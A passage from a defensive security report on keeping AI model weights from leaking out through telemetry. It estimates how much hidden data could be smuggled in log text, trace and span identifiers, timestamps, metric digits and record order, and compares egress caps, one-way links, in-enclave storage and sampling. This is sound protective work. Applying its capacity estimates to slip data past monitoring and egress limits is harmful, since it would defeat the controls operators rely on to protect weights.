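The bound ignores practical difficulties such as lost records. This follows Gligor's advice to assume no noise or delays when measuring covert channels, because a defender can't count on them. In one analysis that Gligor cites, interference from other programs cut capacity by up to 75%, but not on every machine or at all times.

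### Timing, order and record counts

The extra term E is usually small, with one exception. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates several parts of E for a device that would sit at the edge of an AI data center and let outside inspectors verify the center's traffic. The device releases packets on a fixed schedule, so the sender can't hide data in their exact timing.

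The sender could still vary the number of packets. A 100-gigabit link can carry up to 625,000 small packets in each 10-millisecond window, so the packet count can convey about 19 bits per window. That is about 20 megabytes a day, and sending 1 TB would take more than 130 years. Faked hardware failures carry even less. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs should have about 96 real failures a day, and the point at which each one cuts off a response can convey about 13 bits, for a total of roughly a kilobit a day.

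The exception is the order of records. Cankaya and colleagues expected the order of packets from different connections to have a potentially very high capacity, but gave no figure. The same reasoning applies to telemetry. The order of a batch of 1,000 distinguishable records can encode about 8.5 bits per record. At that rate, the 25.9 billion log lines that the example deployment sends in a day could carry about 28 GB in their order. The collector can remove this channel by sorting each batch by a fixed rule before anyone outside can see it. But if it sorts by timestamp and the host writes the timestamps, the host still has some control over the order.

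### Which fields have the most room

Readers can use the bound to rank fields by how much they could hide. The figures in the table are estimates for the example deployment, with ten log lines and 20 spans per request. They apply if an intruder controls all 1,000 hosts and the collector accepts every value described.

| Field | Accepted values | Bits per value | Values per day | Capacity per day |
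|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message in each log line | Any 200 printable characters | 1,314 | 8.6 billion | 1,420 GB |
| Trace identifier | Any 128-bit number | 128 | 0.86 billion | 14 GB |
| Span identifier | Any 64-bit number | 64 | 17.3 billion | 138 GB |
| Start and end time of each span | Any nanosecond within one second | 30 | 34.6 billion | 129 GB |
| Customer label on each log line | One million customers | 20 | 8.6 billion | 22 GB |
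| Last digits of each metric sample | 1,000 endings | 10 | 57.6 billion | 72 GB |
| Severity code on each log line | Eight levels | 3 | 8.6 billion | 3 GB |

Together these fields could carry 1.8 TB a day, slightly more than the fleet's entire response text. Free text accounts for almost 80% of that total, which assumes that the collector accepts any text, as many do. Ordinary log messages vary far less.

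Without the free text, the remaining fields could still carry 378 GB a day, mostly in span identifiers and timestamps. At that rate, sending 1 TB would take 2.6 days. Timestamps get less attention than identifiers because they look like measurements, but few systems need them to be precise to the nanosecond. Cankaya and colleagues list precise timestamps among the data that inspectors can't verify, along with GPU temperatures, fan speeds, power readings and nonces (numbers meant for a single use). Their device doesn't remove any of this data. They rely instead on rules about how much unverifiable data may leave the facility.

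A label with many possible values can hide more data per value than the last digits of a measurement, but the last digits can hide more per day because the fleet sends nearly seven times as many metric samples as log lines. Metrics are also the clearest example of a loose format. If the collector accepts any 64-bit number as a sample, the capacity for hidden data rises from 72 GB to 461 GB a day, which is more than five times the normal compressed size of the whole metric stream. An egress cap sized for the normal stream would block most of that.

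Enumerated codes, which allow only a short list of values, are the safest kind of field. Even a few dozen of them in one record would hold less hidden data than one trace identifier and one span identifier combined.

Some formats include free text where an operator might not expect it. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), the standard for passing trace information between services, defines an optional field where each tracing product can store its own data. The field can have up to 32 entries, each with up to 256 characters of almost any printable text. Services should pass on at least 512 characters in total, which can hold about 400 bytes of data. One such field per request would add roughly 350 GB a day, more than twice the capacity of all the trace and span identifiers.

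### An audit of the trace identifiers

Identifiers deserve a closer look because nearly every tracing system needs them, and because removing free text doesn't affect them. W3C sets the trace identifier at 16 bytes and the span identifier at 8. The only forbidden value for either is all zeros, which makes no practical difference to the capacity. An audit of the example deployment goes as follows:

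- Trace identifiers: 864 million requests × 16 bytes = 13.8 GB a day
- Span identifiers: 864 million requests × 20 spans × 8 bytes = 138.2 GB a day
- Total: 152 GB a day

At that rate 1 TB takes 6.6 days. With 16-fold compression it takes just under ten hours.

A collector can't recognize hidden data in these fields by looking at them, because identifiers are supposed to be random and encrypted data also looks random. Gligor noted the same limit for audit records, which can show that someone used a channel but generally not what passed through it.

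Gligor also recommended random identifiers as a defense. Older operating systems numbered processes in sequence, so one program could signal to another by starting new processes, which left gaps in the numbering that anyone could see. Random numbering reduced that channel to almost nothing, but it worked because a trusted operating system chose the numbers. In tracing, the serving host often chooses the identifiers, so an intruder who has compromised the host can choose them instead.

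The identifiers can carry at most 152 GB, and several ordinary circumstances lower that limit. The most obvious is that a trace usually begins before the request reaches the serving host. Under the W3C standard, a service that receives trace information has to pass it on. Dapr's *W3C trace context overview*, the documentation for a toolkit that connects services, says that a service usually creates a trace identifier only when a request arrives without one. If the gateway chooses the trace identifier and the collector checks that the host has returned the same one, the host can't hide data in that field. This removes less than 10% of the capacity, because the rest is in the span identifiers.

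| Situation | Capacity per day | Time for 1 TB | Time with 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts choose all identifiers | 152 GB | 6.6 days | 9.9 hours |
| Gateway chooses trace identifiers | 138 GB | 7.2 days | 10.9 hours |
| Hosts choose all identifiers, two spans per request | 28 GB | 36 days | 2.3 days |
| Intruder controls only ten of the 1,000 hosts | 1.5 GB | 658 days | 41 days |

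Cutting the number of spans and limiting how many hosts an intruder can reach both help much more. Ten compromised hosts would need almost two years to send out uncompressed weights this way. But serving hosts tend to run identical software, so an intruder who finds a flaw in one may be able to exploit it on all of them.

Requiring fewer random bytes in the trace identifier wouldn't by itself reduce how much data a compromised host could hide there. *Trace Context Level 3*, a draft of a later version of the standard, recommends making at least 7 of the identifier's 16 bytes random. The other 9 could still carry hidden data unless the collector knows what they should contain.

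The audit can also underestimate how much data a host could hide. Spans normally record the identifier of the span that started them, so that engineers can reconstruct the sequence of steps. If the collector checks that this parent span exists, the field can hide only a few bits. If it accepts any number, the field can hide another 8 bytes per span, and the total nearly doubles to about 290 GB a day.

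Compression is a quick way to find fields like these. The identifiers take up only about 2% of the example's 8.6 TB of traces (4% if written out as text), but they hardly compress at all. After the whole stream is compressed 20-fold, they make up more than a third of what remains. A commenter on *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, a forum post about screening model responses, gave the general rule that if data won't compress any further, what remains could be anything. The compressed size of a healthy stream limits hidden data only if a cap enforces it, because a compromised host can send less repetitive records that are still valid.

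### Someone has to read the data

Data hidden in a log is useless to a thief until someone retrieves it from wherever the operator stores the log, whereas weights hidden in a response go straight to the user who requested it. Theft through telemetry therefore requires access to both the serving hosts and the stored records.

An insider who can run code on a serving host can plausibly also read its logs, because engineers who deploy serving software need logs to see whether it works. This is much less certain for an outsider who breaks in through a flaw in the serving software. Control of the host lets that intruder write records, but it doesn't provide an account on the database that receives them.

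At most companies, more people can probably read the logs than can access the hosts. Telemetry exists so that people can diagnose problems without logging in to the machines, and it often feeds dashboards, alerts and outside monitoring services. Each additional reader adds an account that an intruder could take over. But an operator can restrict access to the telemetry from sensitive hosts as tightly as access to the hosts themselves.

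Retrieving the data would also be conspicuous in a well-run system. To collect 152 GB a day from the identifiers, a thief would have to read nearly all of the 17.3 billion span records the fleet writes each day, while an engineer tracing a fault might need only a few thousand. A limit on how many records one account can export would slow retrieval considerably, as would an alert on unusually large queries. Neither helps if the thief can copy the database's files or its backups directly.

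Deleting traces after a short time gives only limited protection. At that rate, one week of traces can hold a complete copy of a 1 TB model, and 30 days of traces can hold several. The thief can read them at any time before the operator deletes them.

### Documented cases

In the best-known case of diagnostic data carrying a secret out of a protected environment, the secret was a Microsoft signing key. In 2023 a group operating from China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, used the stolen key to forge credentials for customers' email accounts. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the key had probably left the company's isolated production network in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program crashes. Software failed to remove the key from the dump, and scanners failed to detect it afterward. Staff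 then moved the dump to a debugging environment on the corporate network, where the intruders could reach it through an engineer's compromised account.

Microsoft partly withdrew this account in March 2024. It had found no crash dump containing the key. But its leading hypothesis was still that operational errors had let the key out of the protected environment, and that the intruders had reached it in a debugging environment through the engineer's account. Microsoft had no logs showing the theft because it hadn't kept them long enough.

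Even with that uncertainty, the case supports the claim that diagnostic data can be easier to reach than the machines that produced it. Access to Microsoft's production network required background checks, dedicated accounts and special workstations, and staff couldn't use email or browse the web there, as they could on the corporate network. Microsoft now prohibits taking such material out of production. Nobody had to hide anything in this case, which may be the more worrying point for model weights. A crash dump can be as large as the memory it copies, so a dump from a serving host could contain a large part of the weights, unencrypted.

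In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in December 2020, intruders disguised their traffic as telemetry. They inserted a backdoor into Orion, a widely used program for monitoring networks, and SolarWinds unknowingly distributed it to customers in a signed update. According to the incident report now hosted by Google Cloud, the backdoor stayed dormant for up to two weeks, then disguised its traffic as that of the Orion Improvement Program, the product's own reporting system. In an analysis published by the network security company Infoblox, Sandin and Ware found that the backdoor returned the results of its commands in messages resembling those reports. It also sent the name of the victim's internal network inside DNS queries, the lookups computers use to find each other's addresses.

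Those reports and queries would have carried a tiny amount of data compared with a set of model weights. The backdoor also contacted the intruders' outside servers, so a network that allowed connections only to approved destinations could have stopped it. That rule wouldn't stop data hidden in a serving host's real telemetry, because the operator's collector is an approved destination.

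## Separating telemetry from responses and keeping it inside the boundary

The simplest way to fit telemetry under an egress cap is to raise the cap. In the example deployment, that means allowing about 650 GB of compressed logs, traces and metrics a day on top of 54 GB of compressed responses. The minimum time needed to steal 1 TB then falls from more than 18 days to 34 hours.

If telemetry and responses share a cap, a thief can use the room allotted to telemetry without access to the logs. A device that counts only total bytes can't distinguish telemetry from responses, so a compromised host could send less telemetry and use the difference for extra responses to an account the thief controls.

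Telemetry and responses also compete for space under the cap. A 10% rise in telemetry uses 65 GB, more than a full day of compressed responses, and telemetry can rise sharply when something breaks. When that happens, users wait for their answers unless someone raises the cap in a hurry.

With separate limits of 54 GB and 650 GB, an intruder who can read both streams could still get up to 704 GB. But each limit can be used only for data sent to its own destination, and the operator can lower the telemetry limit without slowing the service.

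### Separate paths

An operator must first list everything that leaves a serving host. Besides responses and telemetry, this usually includes administrators' logins, hardware monitoring, clock synchronization and requests for software updates. *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), similarly starts from the risks in each data flow when moving data between areas with different levels of trust. It describes the task as more than installing one appliance between two networks.

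The operator can then separate the streams in four steps:

1. Give each stream its own network path. Responses travel to the gateway over one network and telemetry travels to a collector over another. Separate cables and switches are safer than virtual networks on shared equipment, because a changed setting can join two virtual networks.
2. Put a separate counter and limit on each path, in a device that the serving hosts can't log in to.
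3. Allow one destination per stream. The hosts can reach the collector but not the database behind it, and the collector can reach only that database.
4. Remove any general route to the internet, including for DNS lookups, which the SolarWinds backdoor used to send out data.

Moving telemetry off the response path also makes that path easier to police. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the operator blocks any outgoing message that doesn't answer a request. Log lines don't answer requests, so a path that carries both logs and responses needs an exception to that rule, which a compromised host could exploit.

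Experts disagree about how many counters each path needs. In the proposal for Redwood Research, Greenblatt suggested splitting the light in the outgoing fiber so that several independent devices could count the same traffic. Some would be made by unusual processes, in case the ordinary hardware had a backdoor. NCSC's *Security architecture anti-patterns*, from 2019, advises against a similar duplication, in which two firewalls in a row apply the same rules. It argues that the second firewall nearly always adds cost and upkeep for little benefit, and that most systems don't need to withstand an attacker who can break both.

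Greenblatt's redundancy seems justified here, because developers of frontier models do have to plan for such attackers and a device that only counts bytes needs much less upkeep than a firewall. NCSC also points out that firewalls tend to be vulnerable in their management interfaces, which staff use to configure them. A dozen counters would add little protection if an intruder could change all their limits from one compromised administrator's account.

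### The management network

Most servers contain a second, smaller computer, called a baseboard management controller, that keeps running when the server is off. Technicians use it to read temperatures and fan speeds, restart a crashed machine or view its screen remotely. It often has its own network port, so a counter on the main link doesn't count its traffic. At 1 gigabit per second, a common speed for these ports, 1 TB could leave through one port in just over two hours.

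The NCSC paper calls this kind of weakness a "management bypass". An organization builds several layers of defense into its main network but leaves an easier route through the network its administrators use. A typical sign is a single switch connected to the management ports of machines in every layer. NCSC recommends building the same layers into the management network, with different credentials for each layer and a separate entry machine for each zone.

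Intruders can also get in through the management network. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes disguising how weights are arranged in GPU memory, describes how another customer on shared infrastructure could reach a serving host through a common front-end or management network. It gives the example of the XZ Utils backdoor, in which one compromised software package gave network access to otherwise isolated hosts.

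Hardware readings therefore need their own collector, counter and limit, like any other stream. Their volume is small. At 50 readings per host each minute and 100 bytes per reading, the example's 1,000 hosts would produce about 7 GB a day. An operator can set the limit near that figure, and can either turn off remote screens and file transfers or allow them only from inside the boundary.

### Storing and searching telemetry inside

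The strongest option is to keep all telemetry inside the boundary. The hosts send their records to a database there, where engineers also run their searches.

Storage space is not a serious obstacle. The example's logs, traces and metrics compress to 650 GB a day, or about 20 TB a month, which fits on a single large storage server. Keeping a second copy would require a second server.

If engineers work outside and receive only search results, little traffic remains. If 100 engineers each run 200 searches a day and each search returns 100 log lines of 300 bytes, the results total 600 MB a day. With a cap at that level, stealing 1 TB would take more than four and a half years, or 104 days with 16-fold compression, even if every byte of every result were hidden data. Operators can also send out summaries, which contain even less data.

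A more expensive variant also puts people inside the boundary. In the Redwood Research design, an intermediate data center for approved researchers sits next to the inner one that holds the weights. The design limits both what passes from the inner center to the intermediate one and what leaves the intermediate one for the outside. Greenblatt intended it for heavy users of the model, but engineers could also read logs there.

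*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns a similar layout into draft requirements. SL5, or Security Level 5, is protection that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers. A nonprofit task force that worked with AI companies produced the draft, which supplements a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. The draft puts every machine with direct access to the weights in a "Weight Enclave," an isolated network inside a larger one that has no outside connection.

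Two of the controls bear directly on telemetry:

- **SC-7(10), on preventing exfiltration,** calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that the cap holds even if nobody notices an attempted theft. To save bandwidth, developers can place high-volume systems inside the enclave or process outputs before they cross. Processing might mean removing a model's reasoning from its responses or combining many results into one.
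- **SC-7(21), on isolation,** keeps each enclave in a single facility and forbids direct network links between enclaves. Any transfer above the bandwidth limit has to travel on encrypted physical media.

The draft doesn't mention telemetry. It mentions logging only briefly, for tamper-evident records of checks on the AI chips and for the activities of escorted visitors. It also doesn't set bandwidth thresholds, which are meant to depend on the size of the model and the expected attacker. A developer following the draft would have to decide where logs belong and how much of the bandwidth limit they may use.

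The two controls imply different locations for a log database. SC-7(10) would place it inside the enclave because it is clearly a high-volume system. But under SC-7(21), systems that don't need direct access to the weights operate outside, and a log database doesn't need to read them. The draft also calls for as little software as possible inside the enclave, and a log database is a large, complicated program.

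A reasonable compromise would be to put telemetry in a separate compartment, outside the enclave but within the larger isolated network. Logs would then count against the enclave's limit, but a thief who reached them would still have to get the data out of the larger network. The operator would also have to watch physical media, because a box of disks containing archived logs could carry hidden weights past any rate limit.

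Thiergart and colleagues assume that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and call for other controls where they aren't. Even without responses or request records, the example's logs, traces and metrics would break that assumption, because their uncompressed daily volume is 11 times the size of the weights. The draft is also designed mainly for a company using its models internally to automate research, and the network it describes has no publicly accessible components, so a company serving millions of outside users would have to adapt it.

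### Letting the gateway write the record

Request records are the largest telemetry stream in the example deployment, at 36.3 TB a day, and serving hosts don't need to send them. The gateway receives the prompt before the host does and delivers the response to the user. If the gateway writes the record, the prompt and response don't have to cross the boundary again for storage. This removes more than three-quarters of the example's total telemetry without losing any text that a user sent or received.

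| Fact about a request | Where the operator can record it |
|---|---|
| Prompt, settings and customer | Gateway |
| Response as delivered | Gateway |
| Total time and time to the first token | Gateway, with network delays included |
| Time in the queue and interruptions by other requests | Serving host |
| Cache and memory use | Serving host |
| Cause of an internal error | Serving host |
| Hidden reasoning and rejected drafts | Serving host |

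The measurements available only on the host can fit in a small record. Six 4-byte values and an 8-byte request number, which lets the gateway match them to the request's other measurements, take 32 bytes per request. For the whole fleet that is 28 GB a day, less than a thousandth of the original stream. If the gateway assigns the request number and checks it, an intruder could hide data only in the other 24 bytes. Sending 1 TB would then take 48 days, or three days if the data were compressed 16-fold.

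Hidden reasoning is harder to handle because there can be so much of it. At 5,000 tokens per request, it would add about 17 TB a day. Removing it from responses, as the SL5 draft suggests, saves bandwidth at the boundary, but reviewing it later requires storing it inside.

A record from the gateway is also better evidence. A compromised host could send a user one response and log another, whereas the gateway can record what it delivered. In the verification scheme that Rinberg and colleagues propose, the server that handles user traffic logs each input and output, along with the random seed and the model and code versions. A separate machine then re-runs a random sample and looks for differences. The scheme assumes that nobody can alter the log afterward, which would be hard to guarantee if the suspect host wrote it.

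In some designs the gateway is the only machine that has the complete response. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes placing the most capable models behind the strictest egress limits. A weaker model at the gateway would write the full text, and the capable model would only answer the weaker model's questions, under a tight limit on bits. Brown and colleagues also recommend physically separating the machines that hold the weights from those that assemble the final output and send it to users. Otherwise, a compromised server could exploit the fast connections needed for images and other bulky media.

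Keeping request records on a gateway makes it more sensitive. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026) advises that a gateway takes on the highest sensitivity of any network it connects. The records also put customers' private text on a machine that accepts traffic from the internet. It would be safer for the gateway to pass each finished record to a separate store and keep no copy, so that breaking into the gateway wouldn't expose months of conversations.

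### One-way links

A data diode physically carries data in only one direction, for example through an optical fiber with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. Diodes are an established tool in government and industrial networks. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) lists them as a common part of systems that connect networks of different sensitivity, and gives central auditing and monitoring as one use for such systems.

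Factories and power plants use data diodes to send out data while blocking attacks from outside. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of lecture notes on industrial security, describes the usual arrangement. A database inside the plant collects measurements, a diode copies them to a duplicate outside, and office staff read only the duplicate. NCSC's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, written with partners in six other countries, favors the same outward flow. According to Waterfall Security's *How to Apply the NCSC/CISA 2026 Guidance*, a vendor's summary, the guidance strongly emphasizes "push-only" designs that refuse unsolicited connections from outside.

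This arrangement protects a factory better than it protects model weights. Factory operators mainly worry about commands coming in, while AI developers also worry about data going out. A diode that points outward lets hidden weights through as easily as genuine logs, so it needs a byte limit like any other link.

An outward diode still has some value for telemetry, because an intruder can't use the link to send instructions to a compromised host. According to the information security manual of GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, diodes force incoming and outgoing data onto separate paths, which makes it much harder for an attacker to use one path both to launch an attack and to get information out.

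Scraped metrics need an extra step, because a collector inside the boundary has to fetch them first and then push them through the diode.

Diodes that point inward fit the egress problem better. Prompts make up most of the traffic in the example, and an inbound-only cable can deliver them without letting data out. But ordinary network protocols require the receiver to acknowledge each message, and acknowledgments from the serving hosts would travel outward. Even acknowledgments that contain no data can leak information through their timing. Removing them makes the link unreliable, because the sender can't tell whether a message arrived.

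*A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993), from the US Naval Research Laboratory, proposes a Pump that sits between a less secret sender and a more secret receiver. The Pump stores each incoming message in a buffer, acknowledges it to the sender, and separately passes it to the receiver. As long as the buffer has space, the receiver cannot directly control when the sender gets its acknowledgment.

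The Pump can leak information when its buffer is full. A compromised receiver could stop accepting messages until the buffer fills, after which each acknowledgment has to wait for the receiver to free a space. If an acknowledgment takes at least a time t, Kang and Moskowitz put the worst-case leak at 1/t bits per second. The Pump counters this by delaying acknowledgments at random. It bases the average delay on how quickly the receiver has recently been accepting messages, so a receiver that slows down to send a signal also slows all the signals after it. Kang and Moskowitz estimated that with space for n messages in the buffer, the leak falls below 1/(n × t) bits per second.

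For example, if each acknowledgment takes a millisecond, a link without a Pump could leak up to 1,000 bits per second. A thousand hosts with separate links could leak 1 TB in about 93 days. A Pump with a 1,000-message buffer limits the leak to 1 bit per second per link, so leaking 1 TB would take more than 250 years, though a 64-bit key could still get out in about a minute.

The estimate is based partly on judgment. Kang and Moskowitz analyzed three ways of exploiting the Pump. For the third, in which the receiver changes only its average speed, they judged that the bound still held but did not fully prove it, and they planned to run simulations later.

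The Pump doesn't solve the problem of outgoing telemetry. The serving hosts send the telemetry, so acknowledgments travel inward and can't carry weights out, although they could carry instructions in. The operator can do without acknowledgments by having a trusted collector number each record before it crosses the diode. Engineers can then identify missing records from gaps in the numbering and look them up in the inner store.

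### Outside vendors

Many companies send telemetry to outside monitoring firms. When the telemetry comes from a serving fleet, a permitted stream ends on machines the developer doesn't control.

A company may know little about what happens to its data once a vendor holds it, as a recent breach shows. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) describes the theft of data from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used on its API website. On November 9, 2025, Mixpanel discovered that an attacker had entered its systems and exported customer data. It told OpenAI that it was investigating, but did not share the affected data with OpenAI until November 25. The stolen data may have included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and reported that the attacker got no conversations, API requests, passwords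 or keys.

The Mixpanel incident is relevant here because of the 16-day delay, although it involved data about website visitors rather than serving hosts or weights. In the example deployment, trace and span identifiers alone could carry 2.4 TB of hidden data in 16 days, which is enough for two copies of the model. A developer that sent its traces to a vendor could lose that much before learning what an intruder had taken.

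An operator can avoid this by running the vendor's software inside the boundary, if the vendor offers a version that runs there. The vendor's staff may then want remote access to fix problems, which creates another route across the boundary. NCSC recommends limiting this access to the one component the vendor supports and opening it only while someone is working on a specific fault. It also recommends recording every command, so that investigators can tell which of the vendor's employees ran it.

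### What it costs to work inside

Keeping telemetry inside makes ordinary repairs slower. Engineers often diagnose a fault by adding a log line and rerunning the program. Thiergart and colleagues prohibit interactive coding in the enclaves and require all code that runs there to be tested and cryptographically signed. Each new log line would have to go through that process, so a fix that now takes minutes could take hours or days.

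Under the draft, engineers can connect from a distant office only if it meets the same physical standards as the data center. At least two authorized people must be present there at all times, and nobody may bring in a phone or hold a video call. An engineer who gets an alert at night would have to travel to such an office and meet an authorized colleague there before reading any logs.

Remote desktops, which show an engineer the screen of a machine inside the boundary, use far more bandwidth than text. At 1 megabit per second each, 100 engineers working eight hours a day would receive 360 GB of screen images a day, 600 times the volume of the search results in the earlier estimate. An intermediate login server also doesn't make an untrustworthy laptop safe. NCSC warns that malware on the laptop can take over the session after the engineer logs in.

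The inner store is an attractive target because it holds records from every host and its software has to process whatever a compromised host sends. If the internal network is fast and has no transfer limits, an intruder could copy all the weights to the store in minutes, then look for a less protected way out. Brown and colleagues recommend limits on transfers between internal systems as well as at the boundary, and the link from the hosts to the store is a good place for one. The store's backups and discarded disks need the same protection as the weights.

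## Aggregation and sampling

Engineers outside the boundary don't need most of the data in an inner store. They need to know whether the fleet is healthy and, when it isn't, to see a few detailed examples. Aggregation summarizes the fleet's health by merging many records into a few numbers, while sampling provides the examples by keeping some records whole and dropping the rest.

Companies developed aggregation and sampling to save money when monitoring machines they trusted. If a host is compromised, these methods reliably limit the data it sends out only if a machine outside the intruder's control applies them before the data crosses the boundary.

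### Merging metrics across hosts

An aggregator inside the boundary can merge the metrics from the example's 1,000 hosts into one fleet-wide set:

1. Group the incoming samples by metric name and 15-second interval, ignoring which host sent them.
2. Combine each group into one value. Increases in counters and histogram counts can simply be added, while a gauge such as temperature needs an average or a maximum.
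3. Send out one value per group and keep the originals inside.

This cuts metrics from 86 GB to about 86 MB a day, or 1,000 bytes per second. Even if every byte were hidden data, sending out 1 TB of weights would take almost 32 years, or about two years if the weights were compressed 16-fold.

These times depend on the aggregator's output staying limited even if an intruder takes it over. A compromised host could exploit a flaw in the aggregator's software, as it could with the inner store, so a separate device that only counts bytes has to enforce the 86 MB limit.

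An uncompromised aggregator also limits how much data hosts can hide in their readings. If the collector accepts 61 different temperatures, readings from 1,000 hosts can carry about 5,900 bits, while their average, rounded to a whole degree, can carry fewer than six. An intruder who controls only one host can move that average by at most 0.06 degrees, which rounding usually hides. A maximum is less safe because a single host can set it by reporting a high enough value.

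The main drawback of aggregation is that nobody outside can see which host has a problem. A chip running 30 degrees too hot raises the fleet's average by only 0.03 degrees. Reporting the maximum would show that such a chip exists, but an engineer would have to search the inner store to find it. Reporting by rack, with 50 hosts in each, would narrow the search but use 1.7 GB of output a day, enough to exfiltrate compressed weights in 36 days.

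### Histograms, log templates and repeated lines

Histograms, which vLLM already uses for its timings, replace individual measurements with counts of how many fall in each range. Sending every response time in the example as an 8-byte number would take 6.9 GB a day. Histograms with 20 ranges, reported every 15 seconds, would take about 173 MB from all the hosts together, or 173 KB after merging. Engineers could still see that 2% of requests took more than ten seconds, but not whether those requests had unusually long prompts.

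Without a check, a compromised host can put any number in each range of its histogram. The collector can limit how much data a false histogram can carry by comparing its total with the gateway's count of requests. Each host handles 150 requests in 15 seconds, and there are about 2⁸² ways to spread 150 requests over 20 ranges, so each report can carry about 10 bytes. That comes to 59 MB a day for the fleet, less than 1% of what the raw numbers could carry.

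Log templates work in a similar way. CLP keeps both the fixed wording of a line and its variable parts, but a lossy version drops the variable parts and reports only how often each wording appeared. With 500 templates and a 4-byte count per template per minute, the example's logs shrink from 2.6 TB to 2.9 GB a day. A count of failed requests is enough to raise an alarm, but fixing the fault usually requires the dropped details.

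The list of templates should come from reviewed source code, and the collector should count any message that doesn't match a template as "other." Software that learns templates from the logs would let a compromised host add templates containing any text.

Deduplication sends one copy of a repeated line with a count of the repeats. It helps most during failures, such as the earlier example in which error records added 130 GB a day. If the errors are all the same and each host sends one copy a minute, the total falls to 4.3 GB, though engineers lose the exact time of each occurrence. Deduplication helps uncompromised hosts stay under a cap, but it doesn't limit a compromised host, which can make every line different.

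### Sampling at the start of a request

In head sampling, the first program to handle a request decides at random whether to trace it. It attaches the decision to the request as a flag, and every later program records spans only if the flag is set, so each request produces either a complete trace or none.

*Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes how Google sampled traces. On a web search cluster, tracing every request raised average response time by 16.3% and cut throughput by about 1.5%. Tracing one request in 16 raised response time by 2.1%, which was within the margin of error. Google's first production version traced one request in 1,024, and the company was still collecting more than 1 TB of trace data a day. Sampling one request in 1,024 would reduce the example's 8.6 TB to 8.4 GB.

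Google then began moving to a target number of traces per second, with the sampling rate adjusting to the traffic. This suits an egress cap well. In the example, a 1% sample produces 100 traces per second, or 86 GB a day, and would double if traffic doubled, while a fixed target of 100 traces per second would stay at 86 GB. Each trace has to include its sampling probability so analysts can estimate the true totals. For example, a trace sampled at 1% counts as 100 requests.

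Sigelman and colleagues argued that low sampling rates do little harm in busy services, because a notable pattern that appears once will appear thousands of times. This holds for common slowdowns but not for rare faults. If a fault affects 100 of the example's 864 million daily requests, a 1% sample has a 37% chance of missing it.

### Sampling after a request ends

In tail sampling, hosts record every request and send all their spans to a collector. The collector groups the spans by trace and waits for late ones, for 30 seconds by default in OpenTelemetry's version. It then keeps the traces that match its rules, such as those with errors or long delays.

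A third approach keeps the full traces on the machines that produced them until something goes wrong. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefit of Hindsight*, built a system called Hindsight that works this way:

1. Each machine writes all its trace data to a fixed area of memory, discarding the oldest traces as it fills.
2. When software on a machine notices a symptom, such as an error or an unusually slow response, it fires a trigger.
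3. A coordinator follows a trail of addresses that the request left on each machine it visited.
4. Those machines send in their parts of the trace.

Zhang and colleagues compared the three methods on a test system of 93 services modeled on Alibaba's traffic. They marked a random 1% of requests as faults and measured how many of those produced complete traces.

| Method | Faults captured | Peak traffic to the collector | Loss of peak throughput |
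|---|---|---|---|
| Head sampling at 1% | About 1% | 1.4 MB per second | Negligible |
| Tail sampling | Nearly all at 1,000 requests per second, 28% at 3,000 | 78 MB per second | 14% |
| Hindsight | 99% to 100% at every load | 2.6 MB per second | Under 3.5% |

Tail sampling did badly at higher loads because the network and the collector couldn't keep up, so machines dropped parts of traces at random. Making the machines wait for the collector saved more traces but cut peak throughput by 42%. The example deployment would produce 100 MB of spans per second, more than the test's peak, so it would need several collectors.

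Hindsight can also retrieve requests that came just before the one with the symptom. In a file system test, a long queue fired a trigger, and the retrieved traces included all ten resource-intensive requests that had caused the delay. This would be useful on serving hosts, where one very long prompt can delay other requests.

With local storage, a trigger can come too late. Hindsight's default of 1 GB per machine held about a minute of traces in one test and about five seconds in a heavier one. A host in the example writes only 100 kilobytes of spans per second, so 1 GB would hold nearly three hours of them.

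VictoriaMetrics (2026), a company that makes monitoring software, built a variant that stores spans on disk while a central server decides which traces to keep. Each machine sends the server 33 bytes per span, containing the trace identifier, the start and end times and a status code. The server then tells the machines which traces to keep. In the company's own benchmark, this cut compressed outbound traffic by 70% compared with tail sampling.

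### Where the sampler has to run

A compromised host can ignore any sampling rule that its own software applies. It can mark every request for tracing, or fire a trigger for every request, and the volume returns to 8.6 TB a day unless something else stops it.

Hindsight has defenses against excessive triggers. When Zhang and colleagues tested a faulty trigger that fired for half of all requests, limits on each machine kept it from crowding out two rarer triggers. These limits protect against bugs, but they run on the same machine as the trigger, so an intruder who controls the machine can remove them.

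If the collector is outside the boundary, all 8.6 TB crosses before it drops 99% of the traces, even if the collector is entirely trustworthy. The operator saves storage but no egress, and a thief with access to the collector could copy the spans before it drops them. The VictoriaMetrics design has a smaller version of this problem if its central server is outside. The sampling decision requires 33 bytes per span, or 570 GB a day for the example's 17.3 billion daily spans. Almost all of this is identifiers and timestamps, which have a lot of room for hidden data.

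So the sampler has to run inside the boundary, on a machine that the serving hosts can't reconfigure, with a separate byte limit on its outgoing link. The table gives estimates for the example deployment, assuming every byte under each limit is hidden data.

| What may leave | Volume per day | Time for 1 TB | Time with 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traces | 8.6 TB | 2.8 hours | 10 minutes |
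| 1% of traces | 86 GB | 11.6 days | 17 hours |
| Counts of log templates from each host | 2.9 GB | 347 days | 22 days |
| Fleet-wide metrics | 86 MB | 32 years | 2 years |

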